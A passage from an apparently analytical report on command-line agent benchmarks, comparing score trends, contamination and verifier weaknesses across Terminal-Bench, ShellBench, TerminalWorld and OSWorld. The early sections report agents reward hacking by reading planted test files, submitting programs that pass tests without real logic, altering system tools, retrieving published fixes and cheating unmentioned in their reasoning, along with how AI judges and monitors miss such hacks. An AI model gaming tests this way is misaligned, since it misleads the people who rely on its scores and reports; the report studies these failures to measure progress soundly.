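|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |
| GLM 5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

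Even the vaguest warning roughly halved the rate for every model except Gemini. But the warnings didn't always work as intended. When told not to read the folder's contents, GLM 5.2 reasoned in one attempt that running the files might still be allowed.

These rates don't show how much scores on the real benchmark are inflated, because the researchers planted the answers, whereas Terminal-Bench keeps its solutions and tests out of the container while the agent works. Opening a file also doesn't prove bad intent, because the folder's readme explains what the files are for but doesn't forbid reading them. In one attempt, Claude Opus 5 told the user it had read the tests and offered to redo the work without them.

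Other tests of reward hacking give very different results. Roth and colleagues ran four of the models on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions, and the models hacked 78% to 100% of the tasks. On another test, EvilGenie, none hacked more than 2% of the time. Of the four, GLM 5.2 had the highest rate with the planted folder and the lowest on ImpossibleBench. How often a model hacks therefore depends heavily on the opportunity the test gives it.

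Models seem to look for shortcuts mostly when they are struggling. Roth and colleagues found more hacking on harder tasks, and *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found the same pattern in programming problems whose answers could not leak. Nearly every model still tried to recover the answer, first from the project's history and then by searching the rest of the computer. Those attempts couldn't raise a score, but similar ones might on a less secure test. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain) found that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successes on SWE-bench Pro came from retrieving the published fix. The model's score dropped sharply when Jain's team closed off the project history and restricted internet access.

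Something similar happened on Terminal-Bench 2.1. *Sol loves to cheat* (jumploops, 2026) describes a harness in which one agent supervises others. The harness scored 94%, well above the official record, before its developer discovered that GPT-5.6 Sol had started to cheat.

The newest models may cheat less. The security company Gray Swan tested models in 25 scenarios unrelated to Terminal-Bench, and *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports cheating rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates. If the leading models cheat less than their predecessors did, the recent rise in Terminal-Bench scores would understate the real improvement.

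### What the newer defences can stop

The separate verifier container in version 3.0 and later stops an agent from tampering with the verifier's programs or leaving behind altered system tools that make a check pass. But the verifier still has to check files that the agent submits, which can contain fake work. In Terminal Wrench, 62% of the successful exploits involved a program that passed the tests without implementing any real logic, while only 12% replaced or altered system programs, the kind of exploit that a separate container does most to prevent.

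A verifier may also need to run the agent's code, which could then interfere with the grading. Version 4.1 therefore runs that code in a separate process with restricted permissions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*.

Reviewers tighten a verifier when the cheating agent beats it in a trial run, but these runs reveal only the exploits that agent finds, and a stronger model may later find others. Verifiers can also be difficult to repair. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, one AI agent attacked 77 Terminal-Bench tasks while another repaired them, but the success rate of known exploits fell only from 50% to 39%. The repairs worked better against new attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose success rate fell from 39% to 17% even though a weaker model had helped build the defences.

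Neither measure stops an agent from finding a solution online. The only barrier during the attempt is the instruction not to look for one, which Terminal-Bench describes as "surprisingly effective". Roth and colleagues compare it to their vaguest warning, which left cheating rates of 12% to 60%. But the instruction names the forbidden behaviour, so their warning about solution and test files, which left rates of 0% to 7%, may be a closer match.

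The AI judge is meant to catch the rest. Artificial Analysis uses the same agent and model as Terminal-Bench, Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code, to review every passing attempt on version 4.1. It gives the judge the commands, the output, the tests and the reference solution. An agent may read a library's documentation or run a search that finds nothing, but an attempt that copies the answer scores 0. Artificial Analysis publishes the percentage of all attempts that lose a pass this way, which is also how many percentage points the detected hacks would have added to the agent's score.

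The judge will miss some hacks. Bercovich and colleagues tested a similar monitor, set to wrongly flag 5% of honest attempts. It caught 82% of exploits when given the model's reasoning, but only 44% when given just the commands and output. For some models, the rate may be closer to 44% even with access to their reasoning, because the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models often cheated without mentioning it there.

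### Which models fell furthest on new tasks?

A judge cannot detect a solution that a model learned in training, because the model just writes a correct answer. Models could have learned solutions this way since the first release, whose tasks and solutions were public on GitHub, as Epoch AI notes. Terminal-Bench puts a canary string, a unique piece of text, in its files so that AI developers can exclude them from training. This works only if developers filter for the string and nobody copies the solutions without it.

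A model that had memorised solutions to the old tasks should do worse on new ones than its old score would predict. Among the six models with scores on both version 2.1 and version 3.0, Grok 4.5 fell furthest, from 79.3% to 17.8%, but a straight-line fit to the models' log-odds on the two versions predicts 21% for it. The shortfall of about 3 points could easily be chance.

GLM 5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, had the lowest score in the launch results for version 3.0, at 5.1%. Its predecessor, GLM 5.1, had scored 58.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, also in Claude Code. The same line predicts about 4% on version 3.0 for a model with GLM 5.1's score, so GLM 5.2's result is about what one would expect if it was slightly better than GLM 5.1. If GLM 5.2 would have scored 75% on version 2.1, however, the line predicts 14%, and memorised solutions would be a more plausible explanation for the gap.

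The harness is another possible cause, since Anthropic designed Claude Code for its own models. GLM 5.2 may also be weak at long tasks, or may have run out of time under version 3.0's stricter limits. It scored almost 16 points below GPT-5.6 Terra on version 3.0, but its successor, GLM 5.3, nearly matched Terra on another new set of tasks, Terminal-Bench-Science, with 8.1% to Terra's 8.6%. If Z.ai's models owed their earlier scores mainly to memorised answers, one new release would be unlikely to close such a gap, though GLM may just be better at scientific work.

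A large fall in a model's score on new tasks does not prove that solutions to the old ones had leaked. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) replaced the tasks in a coding benchmark with larger and more varied ones. Claude Opus 5.5's score fell from 54.6% to 45.5%, while SWE-2's fell from 50.0% to 23.9%, moving it from third of six models to last. Cognition's tasks are private, so models are unlikely to have memorised the solutions. SWE-2 may instead have been better suited to the older kind of task, or had more trouble with the larger ones.

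If every developer had trained on the old solutions to the same extent, all the scores on version 2.1 would be too high, and comparing models would not reveal it. Progress on new tasks is better evidence. On version 3.0, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 21.1% and Claude Opus 5 scored 42.7%. Opus 5 was released the same month as version 3.0, so its developer had little opportunity to train it on those tasks, although contributors had developed them in the open. On version 2.1, where memorised solutions could have helped, Opus 5 scored 84.6% in independent runs by Vals AI, less than 6 points above Opus 4.8's official score.

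### How many points could these causes explain?

Scores on version 2.0 rose 32 points, from about 50% for GPT-5 to 82.0% for GPT-5.5, and the violations by OB-1, Pilot and ForgeCode affected neither of these two scores.

The 82.0% came from a submitted entry. Terminal-Bench's own run of GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI on version 2.1 scored between 83.2% and 83.8%, depending on the listing, which is equivalent to 78% or 79% on version 2.0. The submitted score may have been 3 or 4 points too high. Chance or different settings could also explain the gap, because jumploops ran the same combination three times on version 2.1 and got 88.8%.

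Weak verifiers could have added at most 16 points, and only if GPT-5.5 exploited all 14 vulnerable tasks and could solve none of them honestly. A more realistic upper estimate assumes that those tasks were as hard as the others. An agent that honestly passed 79% of attempts would then fail 21% of its attempts at them, and turning all those failures into passes would add 14/89 × 21, or about 3 points. Adding the possible 4-point excess in the submitted score gives 7 points, a little over a fifth of the rise. This estimate probably overstates the contribution of weak verifiers, because it assumes that GPT-5 gained nothing from them. But it leaves out memorised solutions and any online answers that also helped in Terminal-Bench's own run.

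Weak verifiers appear to explain less of the rise on version 4.0. Claude Opus 5.5's score rose from 64.8% to 65.8% when its saved work was regraded with the stronger verifiers of version 4.1. The new verifiers also accept some valid solutions that the old ones rejected, which could have offset a few lost passes, but a large number of successful exploits should still have lowered the score.

Undetected hacks or memorised answers would explain Opus 5.5's 10.9-point lead over Opus 5 on version 4.0 only if Opus 5.5 had about 36 more of them than Opus 5 in 330 attempts. Models from other companies have reached similar scores in independent runs. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* lists Kimi K3.1 Pro at 67.2%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra at 64.1%. An exploit that only one model used or a rule that only one submitter broke could not have produced all of these scores,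 but solutions that reached every company's models could still have raised them.

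## Do all kinds of command-line work improve at the same pace?

Different kinds of command-line work probably improve at different rates, although few have scores from two dates on the same tasks. Between June and September 2026, the score of OpenAI's best model nearly tripled on scientific workflows, from 22.4% to 64.6%, but rose by only a third on the company's own data science tasks, from 30.5% to 40.9%. Progress on environment setup and debugging is harder to track because the most detailed results for both come from a single round of tests in May 2026. In those tests, agents did far better at setup than at debugging.

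### The jump in scientific work

The simplest way to compare progress across kinds of work is to measure how much a newer model gains over an older one on each test. OpenAI published scores for GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor on four relevant tests, and for two of Anthropic's models on three of those tests. The gains are in log-odds.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gain |
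|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 22.4% | 64.6% | 1.84 | 21.4% | 52.6% | 1.41 |
| Database migration (internal) | 42.7% | 63.9% | 0.87 | 50.3% | 57.8% | 0.30 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 37.3% | 57.9% | 0.84 | 44.5% | 55.8% | 0.45 |
| Data science (internal) | 30.5% | 40.9% | 0.46 | 34.7% | — | — |

The two internal tests are private and may not be purely command-line work. Even without them, both companies' models gained two to three times as much on scientific workflows as on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

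Terminal-Bench-Science came out in August 2026 with 70 tasks. Of these, 19 are from the life sciences, 17 each from the physical and mathematical sciences, 9 from engineering and 8 from the Earth sciences. Tasks include reconstructing an image, calibrating a sensor and proving a theorem. According to Terminal-Bench-Science, researchers proposed 920 workflows, and reviewers accepted only those that were scientifically sound, checkable by a program and not already easy for leading models. Nine models attempted each task three times. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 30.0%, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored lowest, at 3.3%.

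GPT-6 Astra reached 64.6% about a week later. That week is a poor measure of the pace of progress, because Opus 5 was already about a month old when the benchmark came out. The record rose 35 points in the six weeks between the two models' release dates, which is still several times the usual pace on Terminal-Bench. Progress then slowed sharply, with the record reaching 68.1% by December.

The improvement on the science tasks doesn't seem to look larger just because they are more sensitive to differences between models. Among the four models tested on both benchmarks before September (Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8), a gap in log-odds on Terminal-Bench 4.0 corresponds to a gap of about the same size on the science tasks. If that pattern had held, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 would each have solved about a third of the science tasks. Instead, GPT-6 Astra solved roughly two-thirds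 and Fable 5.1 roughly half.

Task selection probably explains some of the excess, since reviewers rejected tasks that were easy for the older models. The developers may also have trained the new models more heavily on science. Some solutions may have leaked, because contributors developed the tasks in public on GitHub. The scores alone can't separate these explanations. With 8 to 19 tasks in each field, they also can't reliably show which sciences improved fastest.

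### Administration, setup, data processing and debugging

Terminal-Bench covers all four of these kinds of work, but has few tasks for each. Jin and colleagues note that version 2.0 divided its 89 tasks among 16 categories, an average of fewer than six per category. Version 3.0 launched with only overall scores. It has about eleven tasks in each of its seven domains, so the standard error of a domain's score could be as large as 15 points.

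There are also specialised tests, such as SetupBench and EnvBench for setup and ITBench and AIOpsLab for operations. Their tasks differ, so an early score on one is not directly comparable with a later score on another. Bin and colleagues found in their survey that software engineering has the most evidence, while research on operations and data engineering remains fragmented.

System administration means keeping a machine running: starting services, managing user accounts, dividing up disks and changing settings. The longest record comes from AgentBench's Linux tasks, many of which involve this kind of work. Scores on those tasks rose from 42.4% in 2023 to 53.1% in 2025, or about half a percentage point a month. The comparison is rough, so it is only weak evidence that administration has improved slowly.

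Environment setup means installing the right programs, in compatible versions, so that a project will run. The clearest figure comes from TerminalWorld, a May 2026 benchmark on which Chu and colleagues found that eight models passed an average of 87.5% of setup tasks and 78.1% of tasks that involved building and testing software. The benchmark may have left out the hardest setups. An AI agent first had to rebuild the environment for each candidate task, and it failed on nearly half of them, usually because it exhausted its budget or the harness broke down.

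Data processing includes cleaning files, converting formats and calculating summaries. The same eight models passed only 39.1% of TerminalWorld's scripting tasks, which include text-processing pipelines. The closest evidence of how fast data processing is improving comes from OpenAI's internal data science test. Scores on that test rose 10 points in ten weeks between two models, about half as fast as the same two models' scores rose on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

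The models averaged 39.3% on TerminalWorld's debugging tasks, which involve finding the cause of a problem from a crash, a log or a failed test. That average is consistent with the category having only seven tasks. If so, changing one task from solved by no model to solved by every model would raise the average by 14 points. This is too little evidence to rank debugging against scripting or to estimate how fast debugging is improving.

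### Do high scores predict routine competence?

Chu and colleagues built TerminalWorld because they suspected that experts who write benchmark tasks favour difficult puzzles over ordinary work. They started with 80,870 recordings from asciinema, a website where developers share text recordings of their terminal sessions. They removed trivial, sensitive and unsuitable recordings, then used a language model to infer the goal of each remaining session and extract a clean list of commands as the reference solution.

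An agent then rebuilt the developer's environment and wrote the tests. A task was kept only if the reference solution passed the tests and both an untouched container and incomplete versions of the solution failed them. This left 1,530 tasks, of which the researchers checked 200 by hand. The reference solutions use 1,280 different commands, 91% of which do not appear in Terminal-Bench's solutions.

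All eight models ran in Terminus 2 on the 200 checked tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 62.5%, and the average was 54.8%. The models' scores correlated only weakly with their Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores (0.20, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none). Chu and colleagues conclude that Terminal-Bench scores can overestimate competence in real terminal work.

The correlation of 0.20 is weaker evidence than it looks because it depends heavily on GPT-5.5. That model scored 82.7% on Terminal-Bench using Codex CLI at a very high reasoning setting, and 53.5% on TerminalWorld using Terminus 2 at a medium one. Among the other seven models, the correlation is 0.57. With only eight models in total, the 95% interval around 0.20 runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, which allows for a strong relationship or none.

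The 62.5% score probably understates how well agents do routine work. For the checked set, the researchers chose longer tasks and more specialised tools, so its reference solutions have 23% more commands than those in the full benchmark. Tasks that needed 6 to 10 commands had pass rates of up to 70.6%, compared with 25% to 41% for those that needed 21 or more. The number of commands mattered more than how long the human took, since a single command may run for minutes without being hard to write.

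### Everyday requests

ShellBench, from November 2026, tests agents on work that people give to a personal assistant. *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) gives the example of reconciling receipts with a spreadsheet while checking which records are current and flagging a suspicious payment request. The 100 tasks are based on patterns in more than 10 million real requests. A typical request is 43 words long, and the agent has to find what it needs among 188 files, some of them outdated or contradictory.

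Another language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, grades attempts at 90 of the tasks against written criteria, and programs test the other ten. The criteria cover correctness and safety, such as not revealing private details in an email. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion.

GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 62.5% across five harnesses and three effort settings. The best combination, GPT-6.2 Astra in the harness Pi at high effort, scored 70.0%. The models rank very differently on ShellBench than on Terminal-Bench. The table uses ShellBench scores at each model's highest effort setting because most Terminal-Bench 4.0 runs also used the highest setting.

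| Model | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | ShellBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.8% | 52.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 61.8% | 48.9% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 60.9% | 43.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.2% | 64.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.2% | 63.0% |

The two models with the lowest Terminal-Bench scores have the highest ShellBench scores. Both models and the ShellBench judge are from OpenAI, and the judge may favour answers written in a style like its own. Such a bias is unlikely to fully explain the reversed ranking, because Claude Fable 5.2 scored 63.5% with the same judge. The comparison covers only models within 7 points of one another on Terminal-Bench. Over the full range, from small models to the best, the two tests would probably agree much better.

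Newer models have not clearly improved on these everyday tasks. In the results of Koc and colleagues, GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, averaged 58.8%, below the 62.5% of its September predecessor. It scored higher than its predecessor at the highest effort setting (66.4% versus 64.3%) but much lower at the lowest (50.5% versus 60.1%). GPT-6.2 Sol scored lower than GPT-6.1 Sol at all three settings. On Terminal-Bench, by contrast, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 6 points above GPT-6 Astra, though different evaluators ran the two models. GPT-6.2 Astra also cut the average cost of a ShellBench attempt from $1.10 to $0.56, so the improvement may have been in efficiency rather than scores.

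Grading errors may also lower all the scores. When people regraded a sample of individual criteria, they agreed with 186 of the judge's 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails. One failed criterion fails the whole attempt, so if the judge wrongly failed 2% of the criteria that an answer met, a perfect answer to a task with seven criteria would fail about 13% of the time. Part of the remaining 30 to 40 points may therefore be out of reach for any agent.

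### Work that takes an expert days

*LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 20 programming tasks that would take an expert more than 1,000 minutes each on average, about five times as long as the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. The researchers collected 958 university assignments and 50 workflows from real research and engineering, tried them with Codex, and kept a small number that remained difficult. In each task, the agent has to build a project from scratch, add a feature, fix a bug or restructure existing code. The average task has 104 files and over 15,000 lines of code.

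One set of tests checks the new requirements, and another checks that everything that worked before still works. An attempt passes only if it satisfies both sets. Each attempt also receives a partial score for the share of the new requirements it meets.

| Model | Harness | Pass rate | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Codex CLI | 11.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Codex CLI | 10.0% | 39.1% |
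| GPT-5.3-Codex | Codex CLI | 15.0% | 44.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Code | 16.7% | 47.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 16.7% | 50.7% |

Each model attempted each task three times, and the first and third models in the table differ by two passes out of 60, which could easily be chance. Opus 4.6 had the same pass rate as Opus 4.5 but a slightly higher partial score, so pass rates may miss some progress on long jobs. The results date from February 2026, so they don't show what current agents can do, and they are too close together to give a rate of progress.

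Feng and colleagues report that most attempts stalled before completing 30% of the job. In their figures, this is true of the three open models and GPT-5.2-Codex, but only 38% to 47% of the other commercial models' attempts stalled that early. Agents also damaged existing code. Even when they left over 98% of the old functions working on average, 12% to 30% of attempts broke at least one.

Planning was a large part of the difficulty. A human-written plan without code raised Opus 4.6's pass rate from 16.7% to 58.3% and slightly shortened its runs. Letting the agent see its test results and try again, for three rounds in all, raised the rate to 55.0% but took more than twice as long. Both kinds of help gave the agent information it would not have had alone, so neither score measures independent ability, but the results suggest that the agents could already write much of the necessary code.

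### Which failures persist as scores rise?

Agents still often stop with the job wrong or unfinished, as they did in over 70% of failures on AgentBench's Linux tasks in 2023. On TerminalWorld, which limited time but not turns, only 45 of the eight models' 659 failed attempts ran out of time. In the other 93%, the agent stopped on its own or hit an unrecoverable error. The two tests have different limits, so the share has not necessarily risen, but better models haven't removed the problem.

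Chu and colleagues found that in 66.4% of failed attempts, the agent followed a reasonable procedure but got an important detail wrong. In one attempt, the agent wrote a network policy in the standard syntax of Kubernetes, a system for managing containers, although the instructions required a different tool's syntax. In another, the agent treated `v5` as part of a file's name when it was part of the name of the build to run.

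In ShellBench's dinner task, the agent has to choose a restaurant that suits everyone's budget, diet and schedule, and name the files that determined the choice. Koc and colleagues report that 828 of 846 attempts chose the right restaurant, but only 220 passed. Another 518 failed only because they did not name all the necessary files. Most of those answers would have satisfied someone who just wanted a place to eat, but an accountant checking a payment would need the sources.

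A more serious omission occurred in a task about planning an afternoon, where 76% of attempts produced a plan that didn't cover a child's school pickup. Across the benchmark, 11.2% of attempts that met every correctness criterion still failed a safety criterion. The newer models did improve on this measure, from 6.5% for GPT-6 Astra to 4.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra, even though GPT-6.2 Astra had a lower average pass rate.

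Agents are also inconsistent. On ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra passed at least one of three attempts in 75.1% of cases, but all three in only 48.8%. In about a quarter of cases, it both passed and failed the same task with the same harness and settings. Some of that variation may come from the judge.

A fourth problem is that agents persist with a bad approach. Feng and colleagues reviewed 50 failed runs and found agents that made a superficial change, ran the same command, got the same error and repeated the cycle until they reached the step limit. One agent on TerminalWorld spent 56 turns assembling a DjVu document byte by byte, although the container already had two programs for making them. In 55.3% of failed attempts on TerminalWorld, the agent never ran a specialised tool that the reference solution used. That doesn't prove the missing tool caused the failure, because successful agents also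 usually worked differently from the human, with a median overlap of only 21.4% in the commands used.

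## Has command-line control advanced faster than screen control?

Since late 2025, scores have probably risen somewhat faster on command-line tests than on screen-control tests. The size of the difference is very uncertain, partly because agents do much of the work in screen-control tests by typing commands. From spring 2024 to summer 2025, screen control seems to have improved faster, but it started from a much lower level.

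### From OSWorld to OSWorld-Verified

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 369 tasks on Ubuntu, a version of Linux. The tasks use ordinary desktop programs, including a web browser, an email program, a spreadsheet and an image editor, and about a quarter need more than one program. Many begin in the middle of someone's work, with files already open. Thirty are impossible, and the agent has to recognise this.

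At each step, the agent sees a screenshot, an accessibility tree (a text list of the items on the screen and their positions), or both. It replies with a line of Python that moves the mouse or presses keys, such as `click(300, 540)`. In the original tests, the agent had up to 15 steps. A program then checked the final state of the computer, as on Terminal-Bench.

Computer science students who had not used the software before completed 72.4% of the tasks, with a median time of 112 seconds. The best agent, GPT-4, completed 12.2% using the text list rather than screenshots. With screenshots alone, the best model completed 5.8%.

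Agents were already better at the tasks that suited a command line. Across the 26 combinations of model and input that Xie and colleagues tested, the average pass rate was 12.2% on operating-system tasks, more than three times the 3.5% on office tasks. Students did about equally well on both, with 75.0% and 71.8%. The scores are consistent with a set of only 24 operating-system tasks, so the exact ratio between the models' averages means little.

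According to *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), from XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, about ten people spent two months on some 300 reported problems with the test. Websites had changed or blocked automated visitors, instructions were ambiguous, and some checks rejected correct answers. The lab mostly changed the checks rather than the tasks. On the repaired version, the best system, CoACT-1, scored 60.8%, and the best general-purpose model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 43.9%.

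The table shows how scores rose from there. The figures for September 2025 and February 2026 come from gentic.news, the figure for GPT-5.4 from LLM Stats, and the last two from R&D World.

| Date | Score | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 12.2% | GPT-4 (original OSWorld) |
| July 2025 | 60.8% | CoACT-1 |
| September 2025 | 62.9% | An Anthropic model |
| February 2026 | 72.1% | A mid-sized Anthropic model |
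| March 2026 | 75.0% | GPT-5.4 |
| April 2026 | 78.7% | GPT-5.5 |
| June 2026 | 85.0% | Claude Fable 5 |

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected organisations in April 2026, scored 85.4%. These models passed the human baseline, but that baseline came from students using unfamiliar software, some of whom had to guess what an ambiguous instruction meant.

### OSWorld 2.0 and its partial score

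XLANG Lab released a much harder successor on 26 June 2026. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) describes 108 tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours, 48 times as long as the original tasks. In one, the agent has to submit an expenses claim. It reads the company's guide, finds the amounts in receipts, and traces the orders through an email account and a bank's website. A new email arrives while it works and changes what it should claim. The evidence also contains an inconsistency that only the user can resolve, so the agent should ask before submitting.

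The verifier checks the final state of each task against an average of 27 checkpoints. *RSIAgent* (2026), a study of agents that learn from exploring new software, defines the partial score as the average of the task scores, each from 0 to 1, expressed as a percentage. The pass rate counts only tasks with a score of 1.

An agent that met 26 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints on every task would have a partial score of 96% and a pass rate of 0%. The best agent at launch, Claude Opus 4.8, had a partial score of 54.8% and a pass rate of 20.6%. Epoch AI charts the pass rate, while Steel.dev, which tracks published results, ranks agents by partial score.

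The benchmark's 8 August release changed some tasks and their grading. Some developers also report results only for the offline subset, 82 tasks that work without internet access. Steel.dev warns against mixing these results. Claude Opus 5's partial score, for example, is 70.6% in Anthropic's first report, 70.2% on the offline subset, and either 68.3% or 77.7% at the highest effort setting in Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0*. This 9.4-point range is wider than most gains from one model to the next, so only scores from the same release, subset and grader can show progress.

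### Scores over the same months

The table compares the best scores on command-line and screen-control tests over similar periods. It uses log-odds so that gains near the top of the scale are not understated.

| Period | Command-line test | Log-odds a month | Screen-control test | Log-odds a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 (command line), April 2024 to July 2025 (screen) | AgentBench's Linux tasks, 42.4% to 53.1% | 0.02 | OSWorld, 12.2% to 60.8% | 0.16 |
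| November 2025 to April 2026 | Terminal-Bench 2.0, 50% to 82.0% | 0.28 | OSWorld-Verified, 62.9% to 78.7% | 0.14 |

In the earlier period, screen control improved about eight times as fast as command-line control. Repairs to OSWorld explain some of the rise in its scores, and AgentBench's eight-round limit may have held scores down there, but these causes are unlikely to account for the whole gap. General-purpose models working from screenshots improved from 5.8% to 43.9%, almost the same pace as the overall record.

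The order reversed the following winter, when the command-line record rose twice as fast as the screen-control record. According to Epoch AI, about 10% of OSWorld tasks have serious errors, and Terminal-Bench 2.0 had faulty tasks too. If the highest possible score on both tests were 90%, both rates would be higher, but the command-line rate would still be about twice the screen-control rate.

Other adjustments narrow the gap. A later run by Terminal-Bench's own team suggests that GPT-5.5's submitted score of 82.0% may have been 3 or 4 points too high. Using 78.5% as the final score lowers the command-line rate to 0.24 a month. Changing the end date has a larger effect. Between GPT-5.5 in April and Fable 5 in June, the best score on OSWorld-Verified rose from 78.7% to 85.0%, while the best on Terminal-Bench 2.1 barely moved. Extending the period to June gives 0.22 a month for the command line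 (0.19 with the lower GPT-5.5 score) and 0.17 for screen control.

Results from the two months to June are hard to interpret because the command-line test was nearly saturated. Anthropic's own results for two of its models instead show a larger gain on the command line. From Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, the score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 82.7% to 88.0%, or 0.43 in log-odds, while the score on OSWorld-Verified, which tests screen control, rose from 83.4% to 85.0%, or 0.12. The OSWorld-Verified gain is less than 2 points and could be due to chance.

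### The same models on both tests

Comparing the same two models on both tests avoids having to choose dates. It also lets us compare gains on the newer, harder tests, whose records come from a mixture of releases. The table shows the gains for four such pairs, in log-odds.

| Older and newer model | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Gain | OSWorld 2.0 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5 | 23.6% to 53.9% | 1.33 | 20.6% to 31.4% (pass rate) | 0.57 |
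| Claude Fable 5, Claude Fable 5.1 | 42.0% to 55.8% | 0.56 | 36.1% to 41.7% (pass rate) | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra | 37.3% to 57.9% | 0.84 | 65.7% to 72.6% (partial, offline) | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol | 37.3% to 58.2% | 0.85 | 65.7% to 70.5% (partial, offline) | 0.22 |

In every pair, the newer model gained at least twice as much on the command-line test as on the screen-control test. The figures for Fable come from Zeeb's *Claude Fable 5.1 & Claude Mythos 5.1 Benchmarks Explained* (2026), and those for GPT-6 Astra come from OpenAI. Steel.dev calculated GPT-6.1 Sol's OSWorld 2.0 score from OpenAI's statement that it was 2.1 points below Astra's.

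The OpenAI comparisons compare a pass rate with a partial score, which could exaggerate the difference. Three pairs of models have both kinds of score on OSWorld 2.0, so their gains can be used to check this. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the partial score rose by 0.27 in log-odds and the pass rate by 0.24. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, both rose by about 0.57. But from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the partial score rose by 0.54 and the pass rate by 0.92, or 1.7 times as much. Applying that ratio, the largest of the three, to GPT-6 Astra's gain of 0.32 would raise it to about 0.55, still well below 0.84.

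The result for Opus 5 is less certain because Snorkel AI lists the model twice, with pass rates of 31.4% and 44.3%. Both entries use the highest effort setting and the same way of sending actions. With the higher figure, the gain over Opus 4.8 would be 1.12, close to the 1.33 on Terminal-Bench 4.0. The two entries may come from different releases of the benchmark, and only the lower one matches the run that Steel.dev describes.

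Steel.dev notes that Anthropic modified the tasks and the grading for its Fable figures, though apparently for both models. According to Zeeb, both models also scored zero on OSWorld 2.0 whenever their safeguards intervened, whereas on Terminal-Bench an older model took over the blocked cybersecurity tasks. If Fable 5.1's more precise safeguards interrupted fewer attempts, part of its gain on OSWorld 2.0 did not come from better screen control.

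A bigger problem is that Terminal-Bench 4.0 separates models unusually sharply, so any general improvement in ability looks large on it. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol, released a month after Opus 4.8, leads it by 0.65 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 but by only 0.37 in pass rate on OSWorld 2.0. Fable 5, released less than two weeks after Opus 4.8, leads it by 0.95 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and by 0.44 in partial score on OSWorld 2.0.

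These gaps are 1.8 and 2.2 times as wide on the command-line test as on the screen test, although the models came out at almost the same time. Dividing the ratios in the table by two to allow for this leaves the command line ahead by a factor of 1.2 to 1.9. The correction is based on only two comparisons, with different kinds of score in each, so the lower end of that range is hard to tell from no difference.

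Some screen skills improved quickly over the same weeks. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find a given item in a screenshot of professional software, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.9% and GPT-6 Astra 92.7%. This gain of 1.34 in log-odds is larger than Astra's gain on Terminal-Bench 4.0. But finding the right button is only one step of a long task, and the OSWorld 2.0 score rose much less.

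### What time horizons show

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs, which puts different kinds of work on a common scale.

METR assumes that the chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer. Leaving out a correction for lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests, the formula is:

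chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h / t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and h is the model's time horizon. Like the slope in Epoch AI's index, β controls how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get harder. With β at 0.6, the average for METR's software tasks, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8.

METR can estimate both the time horizon, h, and β when it has results for individual tasks. It had only overall scores for OSWorld, so *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) assumed that β was 0.6 and calculated the horizon that would produce each score. METR took the human times from Xie and colleagues' paper and lengthened them to account for the students' failures.

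The comparison covered nine benchmarks. On software, mathematics and science questions, the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. On OSWorld and WebArena, a test of work on websites, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. A horizon 50 times shorter is 5.6 doublings behind. At four months per doubling, that is almost two years, which is also METR's estimate of the lag. Screen control was therefore far behind in March 2025, but there was no sign that it was improving more slowly.

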